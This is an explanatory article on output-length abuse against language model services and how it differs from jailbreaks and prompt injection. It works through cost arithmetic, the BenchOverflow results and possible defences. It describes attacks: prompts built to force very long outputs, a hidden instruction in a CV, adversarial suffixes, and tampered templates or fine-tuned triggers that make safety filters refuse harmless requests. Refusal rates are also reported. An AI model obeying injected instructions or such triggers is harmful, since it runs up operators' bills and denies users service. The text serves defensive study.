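# Output-length abuse, jailbreaks and prompt injection: how to tell apart the threats to a language model deployment

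## How a request is generated, paid for and attacked

Output-length abuse means making a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate far more text than a task needs, at someone else's expense. The damage is the computing time and the bill, and the text itself may be harmless. It is a form of resource amplification, in which a system does far more work than a comparable normal request would need, whether through writing, hidden reasoning or calls to other software. Output-length abuse is easy to confuse with jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes because they all reach the model as text and one message can combine several of them.

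### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end. The step then repeats with the longer text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that nothing goes on underneath except producing the next token.

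A model ends its answer with a special entry in its vocabulary, the end-of-sequence token. At every step, the model assigns a probability to this token, as it does to all the others. When a user has asked for the capital of France and the model has written "Paris", the end-of-sequence token is very probable. When a user has asked for 1,200 trivia questions and the model has just finished the twelfth, it is very improbable, and a thirteenth question follows. The user has postponed the end through the wording of the request alone, without tampering with anything. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, locates the weakness here, because an attacker can steer the model's output, the output determines the number of tokens, and the total work grows roughly in proportion to that number.

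The prompt's author only partly controls the length of the answer, because training also affects it. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026), which measured how much plain requests can lengthen an answer, attributes much of the effect to ordinary helpfulness, because models have learned that users value coverage and that a list should be finished once it is started.

Generation also stops, even mid-sentence, when a response reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens that the operator or provider allows in one response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a ceiling of 128,000 output tokens for that model, and a developer can set a lower one for each request. Anthropic's documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* describes a field in every response that records why generation ended. The model may have finished naturally, reached the cap, filled its context window (the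 total amount of text it can handle at once), or stopped for another reason, such as a refusal. The response also includes the counts of input and output tokens. An operator can use this information to tell a finished answer from a truncated one, but not to determine whether a finished answer needed to be so long.

A low cap on output tokens can limit abuse, but Feiglin and colleagues note that strict limits can also spoil good answers. They add that many deployments have no cap, enforce one loosely, or merely ask the model to be concise. Choosing a cap is harder for reasoning models, which generate extra tokens while working towards an answer. OpenAI says these reasoning tokens can number anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Its interface hides them but counts them against the same cap as the visible text, so a response can hit the cap before any visible text appears, and the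 customer still pays for the input and the reasoning. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out with these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together, which leaves a lot of room for waste.

### What an answer costs

Providers that charge by usage set one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. OpenAI applies the rate for each category to the number of tokens in it and adds up the results:

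cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Reasoning tokens count as output. Input that the provider has recently processed and stored gets a discount, which the example below leaves out.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list put GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same prices for its model, so the same calculation applies to both. Suppose a user sends a 40-token prompt, about two sentences, and the model answers in either 500 or 5,000 tokens, including reasoning.

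| | 500-token answer | 5,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input: 40 tokens | $0.00032 | $0.00032 |
| Output | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| One request | $0.02032 | $0.20032 |
| 100,000 such requests | $2,032 | $20,032 |

The prompts account for $32 of each total. Almost all of the remaining cost depends on when the model stops, and a filter that checks only the size of incoming messages would not distinguish between the two columns.

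The longer answer costs just under ten times as much as the shorter one. The amplification factor is the cost of a suspect request divided by the typical cost of comparable normal requests, so if 500 tokens is the usual length for requests of this kind, the factor here is roughly ten. The result depends heavily on which requests are used for comparison. Gu and colleagues divide by the median cost of a matched set of benign requests, and they warn against choosing that set by output length, because the attack would then affect the baseline. The 5,000-token answer is also 125 times as long as its prompt, but that ratio doesn't help, because a short question can deserve a long reply.

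Hidden reasoning can raise the bill even when the visible answer is short. A reply to the question *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* on OpenAI's developer forum describes a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer. The customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens. At $40 per million tokens, that costs about 13 cents, compared with just over 1 cent for the visible text alone.

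Agents also multiply the cost of a request. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine and acting on the results. Each result goes back into the model as input, and the tools may have their own charges. OpenAI, for example, charges $10 per thousand web searches, plus the cost of the tokens the searches add.

### Who pays

A request can involve four parties. The provider runs the model. The operator builds an application on it, such as a shop's help desk. The user sends the request. A third party supplies tools or documents, such as a web page or a CV, that the model uses while handling the request, and may not know the application exists. One organisation can fill two of these roles. For example, a bank that runs its own model for customer support is both provider and operator.

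Under pay-per-token access, the account holder pays for each token. A developer who requests 5,000 unnecessary tokens wastes 20 cents of their own money, and the provider still gets paid. An attacker therefore has little to gain unless they can use somebody else's account or influence the material that somebody else's model reads.

With a free or flat-price service, the provider bears the extra cost. Anthropic, for instance, offers Claude Fable 5.2 by subscription as well as by the token. A subscriber pays the same fee whether an answer is short or long, but a long answer takes more work from the provider's computers.

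The most exposed arrangement is an application whose operator pays. The shop's customers use its chat window for free, and the shop is billed by the token. Sending the 100,000 prompts in the table costs the sender almost nothing, while the difference between short and long answers costs the shop $18,000. Gu and colleagues argue that a report of any amplification factor should also state the attacker's effort, and the comparison of arrangements supports this. A developer who causes a tenfold amplification in their own account pays for it themselves, whereas a customer using the shop's chat window can impose the same amplification on the shop at almost no expense.

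Long answers for one customer can also slow down service for the others, even when that customer pays in full, because requests from many customers share the same processors and memory. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that induce excessive generation, describes harm to both providers, who lose capacity and spend more, and users, who face delays, unreliable service and higher bills.

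### What an attack can damage

Security specialists traditionally sort damage by which of three properties of a system it affects. Confidentiality means information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means data and results stay correct and free of unauthorised changes. Availability means the people who rely on a system can use it when they need it.

Denial of service is an attack on availability that makes a service slow or unavailable to its other users. In the familiar kind, a flood of traffic exhausts a network or a server. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker can instead send prompts that each trigger a disproportionate amount of computation. A single well-formed prompt of ordinary size may pass the filters that stop a flood. The answer may also be entirely correct, in which case an operator who monitors only answer quality will not notice the attack. Whether the service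 is disrupted depends on its spare capacity, its caps and how much its users share. A tenfold increase in computation may have no noticeable effect on a half-idle server but cause long queues on a full one.

Denial of wallet harms the party that pays for a service by running up its bill while the service keeps working. It fits the three properties less neatly. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, lists "increased computation" under availability, and defines an availability attack as one that disrupts other users' timely and consistent access. But the shop in the example has lost $18,000, and its customers may have had prompt answers throughout. Availability fails in the usual sense only if the budget runs out or the shop switches the assistant off. Financial loss and loss of availability share a mechanism, so it is reasonable to group them,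 but a working service does not prove that no damage has occurred.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its rules forbid. A trivial example is a user who gets a model to swear, though its provider trained it not to, by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. This leaks no secrets and doesn't slow the service for anyone. NIST puts such attacks in a separate category, misuse enablement, alongside availability, integrity and privacy (its counterpart to confidentiality).

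Prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It works because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text, with no firm boundary between them. In the direct form, the user supplies the instructions. Suppose the shop's system prompt (its standing instructions to the assistant) says to discuss only shoes. A customer then types a message, presented as a note from the manager, telling the assistant to write a poem. The injection succeeds if the assistant writes it.

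Indirect prompt injection comes through a document, web page or tool result that the model reads, rather than from the user. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system directly. The recruiter is both the user and the victim, and NIST observes that the user is often the victim of such attacks.

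An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that someone adds to the end of a prompt to push the model towards a chosen behaviour. It often looks like gibberish to a human reader. A harmless suffix might make a model begin every reply with the word "banana". The person who sets up the search chooses the target behaviour, which can as easily be giving a forbidden answer as giving a very long one.

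More than one of these terms can apply to the same attack, because each describes a different aspect of it. "Jailbreak" means that the model was made to break a rule, "prompt injection" that an instruction came from someone without the authority to give it, "adversarial suffix" describes how the text was made, and "denial of wallet" describes the financial loss. If a third party plants an instruction on a web page that makes an operator's agent produce very long output, the attack is an indirect prompt injection and, if the bill is large enough, also a denial of wallet. For the same reason, NIST lists indirect prompt injection under several attacker goals.

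Feiglin and colleagues give the example of a request for 1,250 numbered riddles of varying difficulty. It breaks no rules, overrides nobody's authority and contains no unusual strings. A teacher stocking up for the school year, a bored student, or somebody with a grudge against the company that pays for the tokens could all send it with the same wording.

An operator could classify a request by its wording, the route by which it reached the model, its author's aim, or the harm it does. Wording cannot separate the teacher from the saboteur. The route narrows down who could have written the text, but not why they wrote it. The aim distinguishes an attack from an accident, but an operator can rarely observe it. Harm is easier to measure, but it can occur without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues recount that when the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1, heavy traffic and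 an underestimate of the computing power the model's reasoning would need used up the available capacity and disrupted the service.

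## Ordinary requests for very long answers

Feiglin and colleagues published their benchmark, BenchOverflow, in January 2026. They built it from requests like the one for 1,250 riddles, and they use the name Overflow for the excessive text that such requests produce. By their definition, an Overflow prompt looks benign and declares no hostile purpose. It doesn't tell the model to ignore its rules, extract data by an indirect route, or contain an adversarial suffix. They assume that the sender is an ordinary user who can only type into the public interface and cannot change the training data or the system prompt, or get around the output cap.

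All three authors work at DeepKeep, a security company in Tel Aviv that has an interest in long answers counting as a security problem. However, they have released the full set of prompts, so anyone can repeat the measurements.

### Nine ways to ask for too much

The benchmark contains nine kinds of request. The table gives an example of each and its typical effect.

| Kind of request | Example | Effect on length |
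|---|---|---|
| Explicit forced length | A travel poem of 1,000 stanzas | Often reaches the cap |
| Tokenizer stress | The numbers from 1 to 10,000, written out in words | Often reaches the cap |
| Quote | The full text of Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* | Many very long answers |
| Infinite generation | A poem that never ends | Many very long answers |
| Recursive details | Twenty literary works, with three detailed interpretations of each | Many very long answers |
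| Change forms | The United Nations Charter as a musical score | Moderate increase |
| Implicit large enumeration | Every whole number that fits in 32 bits | Moderate increase |
| Roleplay simulation | Sixty journal entries by three astronauts on Mars | Moderate increase |
| Stepwise explanation | The sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, with every addition shown | Moderate increase |

An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote the prompts. The researchers told it to help a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. For each kind of request, they gave it a description, five to eight good examples and three or four near misses. It wrote more than 300 prompts of each kind, and the researchers drew 100 of each for the experiment.

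They sent every prompt four times to each of nine models. Three were commercial models on their providers' default settings (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet), and six were small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They capped every answer at 5,000 tokens. As a baseline, they used 100 prompts from OpenAssistant Conversations, a community collection of ordinary requests to an assistant. Each model therefore gave 3,600 answers to the requests for long answers and 400 to the baseline prompts. These models are older than the models priced above, and providers change their defaults, so the pattern of results is likely to last longer than the exact rates.

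For each model and kind of request, Feiglin and colleagues reported the share of answers above 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, with the last threshold identifying answers that ran into the cap. All nine models wrote longer answers to the benchmark's prompts than to the ordinary ones, and most kinds of request pushed many answers past 1,000 tokens. The 3,000-token threshold separated requests that drive a model towards the cap from those that only make it wordy. Two kinds of request dominated at 5,000 tokens: those that name a huge target, and tokenizer stress, which asks for text that uses more tokens than it appears to.

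A request for 1,000 stanzas reached the cap more often than a request for a poem without end, probably because the target number makes it clear at every step that the poem is unfinished. An endless poem has no target, so the model can bring it to a natural close at any point.

### How repeatable the effect was

For most models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the four answers to a given prompt had nearly the same length. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the larger Qwen model and both Llama models, the answers varied by more than 1,000 tokens on a noticeable share of prompts, and the same prompt sometimes produced both a short answer and a very long one.

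Some of this consistency in length comes from the 5,000-token cap. If all four answers to a prompt reach it, they have the same length, even if one would otherwise have ended at 6,000 tokens and another at 60,000. Feiglin and colleagues acknowledge that temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, can also change answer length considerably, and that they did not study its effect.

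Answer lengths were less consistent between different models than within the same model. The researchers measured the correlation between the lengths of two models' answers to the same prompts, where 100% means that the lengths rise and fall in perfect step. The correlation was about 70% between the two Llama models, but only 23% between the two Gemma models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet correlated most broadly with models from other companies, with some values just above 50%. Roleplay and step-by-step requests had similar effects on different models, while endless requests did not. On requests with an explicit target, one pair of models had a negative correlation. An operator who switches models therefore can't assume that the old list of expensive prompts still applies.

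In tests by Feiglin and colleagues, GPT-5's answers to ordinary prompts averaged 1,933 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,066. Whatever the distribution, these figures imply that at least four in ten answers were longer than 1,000 tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of ordinary prompts as rarely exceeding any of the thresholds. The researchers used OpenAI's token counts, which include hidden reasoning, so users probably didn't see some of this text. An alarm set at 1,000 tokens might work for Claude Sonnet, whose ordinary answers averaged 310, but it would go off very often on GPT-5.

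### A reminder to be brief

As a simple defence, the researchers also added one fixed sentence to every prompt, asking for a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration. This shortened answers to the benchmark's requests on all nine models, though by very different amounts. It worked well for roleplay, endless writing and some of the requests for layered detail, because their length depends on style and scope. It worked less well for tokenizer stress, because a list of the numbers from 1 to 10,000 is long even in the tersest style.

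To find out what the sentence costs honest users, the researchers added it to the ordinary prompts too. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, graded each reply as a full answer, a partial answer or no answer. Its instructions were not to reward unnecessary length. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Average tokens, without reminder | Average tokens, with reminder | Full answers, without reminder | Full answers, with reminder |
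|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,301 | 152 | 85.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 | 70 | 78.2% | 32.8% |

GPT-5 used 29% fewer tokens with no measurable loss of quality; a rise of one percentage point over 400 answers is within the range of chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 92% fewer, but its average answer shrank to two or three sentences and its share of full answers fell by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of the lost full answers became partial answers, and the share of replies that failed to answer at all rose only from 0.2% to 1.3%.

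Feiglin and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off where predictable length matters most, but that depends on the traffic. If one request in a thousand asks for an absurdly long answer and the operator adds the sentence to every request, more than a third of the other 999 would no longer get a complete answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The automatic grader may also have made mistakes, although human reviewers mostly agreed with the 100 grades they checked. An error of a few points would not change the conclusion for Gemini or the small open models.

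### From weak requests to effective ones

In October 2024, plain requests looked like a poor way to exhaust a model. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested seven models with 125 requests for repetition, recursive patterns, counting, long articles and source code, with targets from 1,000 to 16,000 words, lines or repetitions. They set the output cap as high as each commercial service allowed, or at 16,384 tokens for open models, but the models averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. Most either declined or stopped far short of the target.

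Gao and colleagues concluded that there is a limit to how long an answer natural instructions can produce. They traced this limit to fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. A model that has seen only fairly short examples writes fairly short answers. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten examples, one of which was a long repetitive text, and varied the length of that text. Making the text longer led to longer answers to requests for repetition but did not affect the other four kinds of request, so the limit seems to depend on the type of task rather than being fixed for the whole model.

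An average below 2,000 tokens is consistent with BenchOverflow, which mostly counts how many answers pass a threshold, and which used newer models and a wider range of requests. People want models that can write a long report or a complete program, and developers can meet that demand by training on long examples. But if Gao and colleagues' explanation is right, the same training can lead models to give longer answers to plain requests.

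A second dataset supports the newer result. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *NaturalSloth*, a paper at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, that attackers often don't need to tamper with a prompt. They started with human-selected requests that were naturally worded but impractical and pointless as tasks, then used several cooperating AI agents to generate many more. These requests consistently produced excessive output from a wide range of commercial and open models, even without jailbreak techniques. Adding those techniques increased the effect.

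In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that plain requests produced answers of comparable length to computer-optimised prompts, and took 100 to 500 times less money and time to prepare. The plain requests were also shorter, which makes them harder to catch with a filter that looks for long or convoluted input. By contrast, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, used automated search to find short strings that delay the end-of-sequence token. An attacker has little reason to begin with such a search, though it may still be useful against a model that ignores plain requests.

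### One wording, several purposes

BenchOverflow records only the prompt and the length of the answer, so it doesn't distinguish a bored student from a saboteur. Yet Feiglin and colleagues call their nine kinds of request "attack vectors", describe the sender as an adversary, and obtained the prompts by asking GPT-4o to help with an attack. This is consistent only if "attack vector" means a route that an attacker could use, not that everyone who sends such a request is attacking.

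Chen and colleagues describe very similar material in the opposite way. They say the requests look benign but have "malicious intent", which the agents were meant to preserve when writing new ones. That description is fair in a laboratory, where the researchers chose the requests to waste computing time, but an operator who receives the same request from a stranger doesn't know why it was sent.

Chen and colleagues offer one feature that an operator could look for in the text itself, which is that the task is pointless. Some of BenchOverflow's prompts clearly fit this description. One asks for every whole number that fits in 32 bits. There are more than four billion of them, and even at one token each, the list would take over 33,000 responses of the maximum length that GPT-6 Astra allows, so nobody can be counting on getting all of it. Another concerns the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000,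 which has a one-line solution. But a history student may well want the full text of *Common Sense*, and somebody who runs a weekly pub quiz could use 1,200 trivia questions. A pointless task doesn't prove bad intent either, since a child might ask for all the numbers just to see what happens.

The word "excessive" in the definition is also a problem, because BenchOverflow counts tokens in absolute terms. If a user asks for 1,200 trivia questions with answers, and each pair takes 25 tokens, the full list takes 30,000. A model that reaches the 5,000-token cap has written only 200 of the pairs, so its answer is very long but incomplete. The benchmark is good evidence that plain requests produce long answers, but judging whether the length was needless requires considering the task as well as the token count.

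Whether an Overflow prompt overrides anyone's instructions depends on where the user sends it. In the experiments, the only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant, so there was nothing to override. But suppose the shoe shop's system prompt limits every answer to 100 words, and a customer asks for the 1,250 riddles and gets them. The model has then followed the customer against the operator's instructions. If the customer had no authority to lift the limit, the same prompt the researchers used starts to look like a direct prompt injection.

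### Reliability, price or security

Some researchers study needlessly long answers that no attacker caused. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, note that models sometimes write far too much about basic arithmetic and still get it wrong. They score models with the harmonic mean of accuracy and economy with tokens, which stays low if either is low. For an accuracy of 0.9 and an economy of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, in *DNR Bench*, wrote 150 trick prompts that people find easy to answer, to test whether reasoning models can avoid generating unnecessary text. They call the prompts adversarial, meaning only that they are deliberately tricky.

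If long answers are this kind of problem, the remedies are better training and sensible prices. A customer who pays by the token and asks for 1,000 stanzas is paying for the length they requested. Feiglin and colleagues accept much of this. They present length control as a matter of reliability, cost and energy use, and suggest that buyers use the benchmark to choose models that waste less.

They also believe it can be a security matter, giving the example of a bank that runs its own model for customer support. An attacker posing as a customer sends request after request that produces a long, rambling reply. Each request is harmless, but together they use up the token budget and slow down customers with urgent business. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of attacks on language models by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites BenchOverflow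 as its reference for the category "Service Disruption". The researchers found such attacks in 49 of the 932 studies they collected, compared with 712 for jailbreaks, and none of the six public benchmarks they examined tests for them. They argue for a separate category because these attacks target availability and not content, so a test that looks only for forbidden text will miss them.

The price plan affects which view is more convincing. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that make models think for far too long, points out that many services charge a flat fee for unrestricted use, which undermines the argument that customers get what they pay for. The argument also fails for the shoe shop, where the operator pays.

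The security view also depends on the assumption that long answers hurt other users, but the evidence for this is more mixed than the bank example suggests. Wang and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor and made between half and three quarters of the requests malicious ones designed to produce long output. They report that other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer, though they also describe the wait as rising from 7 to 8 seconds, which would be closer to 14% but still modest. The delay is small because of continuous batching, a standard technique in which a server works on many requests at once and starts a new one as soon as any of them finishes. A short request doesn't have to wait for a long one to end, so most of the delay falls on whoever sent the long request.

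This protection lasts only while the server has memory to spare. The server keeps working data for every unfinished answer, and that data grows with each token. Once the memory is full, new requests have to queue. When Wang and colleagues coordinated a stream of plain long requests to keep the memory full, the average wait for the first token of a reply rose from 0.15 seconds to about 11 seconds on the same model. They had switched off input filters, and a large commercial service has far more than one processor, so the figures don't translate directly into a risk for ChatGPT or Claude. They suggest that a few long requests are mainly a question of who pays when the server has spare memory, but that a coordinated flood of the same prompts can deny service to others.

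### What an output cap settles

A simple objection to all of this is that the operator can cap the length of each answer. BenchOverflow capped every answer at 5,000 tokens and assumes that the user can't get around the cap. Even the endless poem stopped there, after 20 cents' worth of text at the prices above. A cap therefore eliminates the risk that a single message will generate text forever and run up a ruinous bill.

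Feiglin and colleagues warn that strict caps can spoil good answers. They do not test this, but their baseline supports it. A cap of 1,000 tokens would have cut off at least four in ten of GPT-5's answers to ordinary prompts, some perhaps while the model was still reasoning. A looser cap leaves those answers intact but allows more waste. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, the longest possible answer is 2.6 times the average length of GPT-5's answers to ordinary prompts, and 16 times the average for Claude Sonnet.

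How much a strict cap hurts depends on what the application is for. BenchOverflow concentrates on open-ended services, such as chat assistants, creative writing tools and systems shared by a whole institution, where a request for a long text may be reasonable. For the shoe shop, the objection is largely right. Hardly any question about shoes needs 5,000 tokens, so the shop can set a low cap and lose very little, provided it leaves enough for whatever reasoning its model does. The company behind a novel-writing tool can't do the same without making its product worse.

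A cap on the length of each response also doesn't limit how many responses a user can request. The 100,000 long answers in the earlier example cost the shop about $20,000, and all of them would have fitted under BenchOverflow's cap. An operator can add an hourly or monthly budget for each user, which still allows an occasional long text. An attacker can get around the budget by spreading requests over several identities, as Wang and colleagues note. A budget will also sometimes stop an honest user who has a lot of work to do.

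Other defences adjust to the situation instead of fixing one number in advance. *PD3F* describes a two-part framework. When a service is busy, the first part schedules requests according to an index of the resources they use, so that demanding ones take less computing time away from the rest. The second part intervenes during generation to curb excessive output. It is still difficult to tell an excessive answer from one that is merely long when the request is natural. Chen and colleagues report significant limitations in the existing defences they examined, and call for new ones designed for plain-language requests.

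## Long answers, refusals and jailbreaks

A jailbreak can succeed even if the model outputs only one word. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes an example in which a user demands a yes-or-no answer about whether a private person's phone number starts with a 5. Either answer could reveal private information, so the model should decline. The example's wrong response is "NO", which takes fewer tokens than a polite refusal.

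Researchers who study jailbreaks count how often forbidden content appears, even in short answers, while those who study length abuse count tokens, even when the text is harmless. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The two are connected because a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal, which is usually a very short answer.

### Which long requests models refuse

In BenchOverflow, Feiglin and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label every answer as a refusal or not. Explicit, implied and partial refusals all counted, but an answer that opened with a disclaimer and then carried out the task did not. The table shows the refusal rate for five of the nine models.

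| Kind of request | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item in a vast class | 73.0 | 88.3 | 76.8 | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| An extreme length | 10.0 | 28.0 | 58.8 | 82.0 | 78.3 |
| Tokenizer stress | 12.0 | 36.3 | 6.8 | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| A long quotation | 5.0 | 80.5 | 33.1 | 44.0 | 62.3 |
| Endless writing | 10.0 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Roleplay | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
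| Ordinary requests | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The models most often refused requests for every item in a vast class, at rates from 45% for the smaller Llama model to 92.8% for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-5 refused only 10% of the requests for an extreme length, one of the two kinds of request that most often led to answers that reached the cap. Across all nine kinds of request, GPT-5 refused about 13% on average and Gemma 2 9B about 45%.

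Few of these refusals can have been about forbidden content, because the prompts ask for almost none. Four billion numbers don't fit into any answer, so an answer that points this out is correct. An endless poem is also impossible, but a model can write part of one and stop, and no model refused more than 10% of those requests. The refusals to produce long quotations are harder to explain, because the requested texts were in the public domain. Claude Sonnet refused 80.5% of these requests and GPT-5 refused 5%. Training that discourages models from reproducing copyrighted books might explain the difference.

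Feiglin and colleagues suggest that developers reward different things in training. They think Gemma 2's training probably encouraged it to reject exaggerated demands, while GPT-5's penalised long answers less. They connect the lighter penalty to the Model Spec, which they describe as sometimes favouring longer answers that a user can use immediately. They did not test this guess about training, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5 refused 73% of the requests for every item in a class.

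### Refusals that run to thousands of tokens

A refusal saves money only if the model then stops. Feiglin and colleagues found that several models' answers ran close to the 5,000-token cap even when the grader labelled them refusals. The models turned down the request and then carried on with explanations, moral commentary or part of the task. This happened mainly with requests for an extreme length and tokenizer-stress prompts. Refusals to list every item in a vast class were often shorter than 1,000 tokens.

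A refusal rate can be misleading because a refusal can itself be very long. Qwen3 4B refused 82% of the requests for an extreme length, more than any other model in the study, but Feiglin and colleagues name it among the models whose refusals ran close to the cap, along with GPT-5, Gemma 3 4B and both Llama models.

They also describe answers in which a model apologised that the full task would take too long, offered a short version, and then wrote several thousand tokens. When they added their reminder to be concise, the model sometimes still apologised but no longer wrote the long text afterwards.

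The labels are not perfectly reliable. Human reviewers largely agreed with the sample they checked, as they did with the grades for answer quality, but when the text is thousands of tokens long, a partial refusal is hard to distinguish from a disclaimer followed by a real answer. GPT-5's token counts also include hidden reasoning, so some of its long refusals may have been short replies after a lot of reasoning. Neither point matters much to whoever pays the bill, because the tokens cost the same whatever the label.

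### How a jailbreak can raise the bill

When refusals are short, they work as a cost limit. If *r* is the share of requests that a model refuses, the average output is:

average output = *r* × length of a refusal + (1 − *r*) × length of a full answer

Suppose that, for a set of requests, a refusal takes 100 tokens and a full answer takes 5,000. A model that refuses 90% of the requests generates 590 tokens per request on average. If an attacker reduces the refusal rate to 10%, the average rises to 4,510 tokens, more than seven times as many. The average rises because the model answers more of the requests, not because its full answers get longer.

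The gain is much smaller if the model already refuses rarely. If it refuses 10% of requests, removing every refusal raises the average from 4,510 to 5,000 tokens, or by 11%. The gain is also smaller if refusals are long. If each one takes 4,000 tokens, reducing the refusal rate from 90% to 10% raises the average from 4,100 to 4,900 tokens, or by about 20%.

This helps to explain why Chen and colleagues got excessive output from plain requests alone, and even more when they added jailbreak techniques. Plain requests work when the model complies. Jailbreak techniques can add cases in which it would have refused, so how much they add should vary with the model and the request. In the 2024 tests by Gao and colleagues, most models either refused or stopped far short of the target. Overcoming refusals would have solved only part of an attacker's problem, since it doesn't help with a model that,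 for example, accepts a request for 16,000 words but stops after 1,500.

A jailbreak technique does not always produce a jailbreak. For example, a user might get a model to write out 10,000 numbers, which it would usually avoid doing, by presenting the task as a game. No rule forbids the resulting list, but the user has used a jailbreaking method to increase the cost of running the model. In *Crabs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) likewise disguised a request for long output to get it past a model's defences.

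Attackers can also use demanding tasks to weaken a model's safety behaviour, as *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) describes.

### Turning a safety filter against its users

An attacker can also cause harm by making a service refuse more requests. Many services use a safety filter, often a separate model, to check each request and block it if it appears unsafe. A jailbreaker tries to get an unsafe request past the filter. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied the reverse attack, which makes the filter block harmless requests so that honest users can't get an answer. They also tested models that refuse because of their own safety training.

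In their main scenario, the victim uses an app that adds a stored template to every question before sending it to the server. The attacker alters the template, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the app or by persuading the victim to install a doctored version. The altered template then adds a short string to every question, which triggers the filter. The researchers found these strings by automated search, favouring ones that were short and not obviously harmful. Some were adversarial suffixes.

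The attack worked best when the researchers had full access to the filter's internals. Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta, blocked 97.4% of harmless requests when a string of about 30 characters, made only of English words, was added at the end. With no restriction on the characters, it blocked 98.8% of requests with the string at the end and 83.5% with the string at a random position. The first version of Llama Guard was harder to trigger, blocking 53.5% with strings at random positions. Zhang, Xiong and Mao conclude that developers had paid too little attention to false alarms.

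The results were much weaker against GPT-4o, a commercial model. Without access to its internals, the researchers got it to refuse between 12% and 15.5% of harmless requests, depending on where they put the string. Strings developed against Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. The paper attributes this resistance to reasoning, but that explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense.

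The researchers also tried an attack through fine-tuning, using 20 examples to teach the model to refuse whenever an ordinary-looking trigger sentence appeared and to answer normally otherwise. When the trigger was present, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the victim's prompts.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao then tested two defences designed against jailbreaks. One makes random changes to the text before the filter checks it, and the other adds a protective prompt. Both made the attack less effective, but with either in place the filter caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. The researchers recommend ordinary protection against tampering and phishing, and a manual check when an unusual number of requests fail. This seems sensible, since the main attack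 begins with somebody altering the user's software or settings. Such an intruder might crash the app instead, but a crash is easier to recognise as sabotage than a stream of apparently genuine refusals.

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists this attack under denial of service, next to attacks that exhaust computing resources. But it defines the main objective of denial of service as overwhelming a service's resources, which doesn't fit this attack. A blocked request produces a short refusal, or nothing if the filter stops it before it reaches the main model, so the operator's bill may even fall. The attack is a denial of service because users lose access, but it doesn't amplify resource use, so an alarm for expensive requests would miss it.

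Zhang, Xiong and Mao call the template version prompt injection because the attacker inserts text into someone else's prompt. It doesn't qualify under the narrower definition used here, since the string contains no instruction for the model and works only because the filter misclassifies it.

### Content and cost

For requests that do get an answer, content and cost can combine in four ways.

| | Normal cost | Excessive cost |
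|---|---|---|
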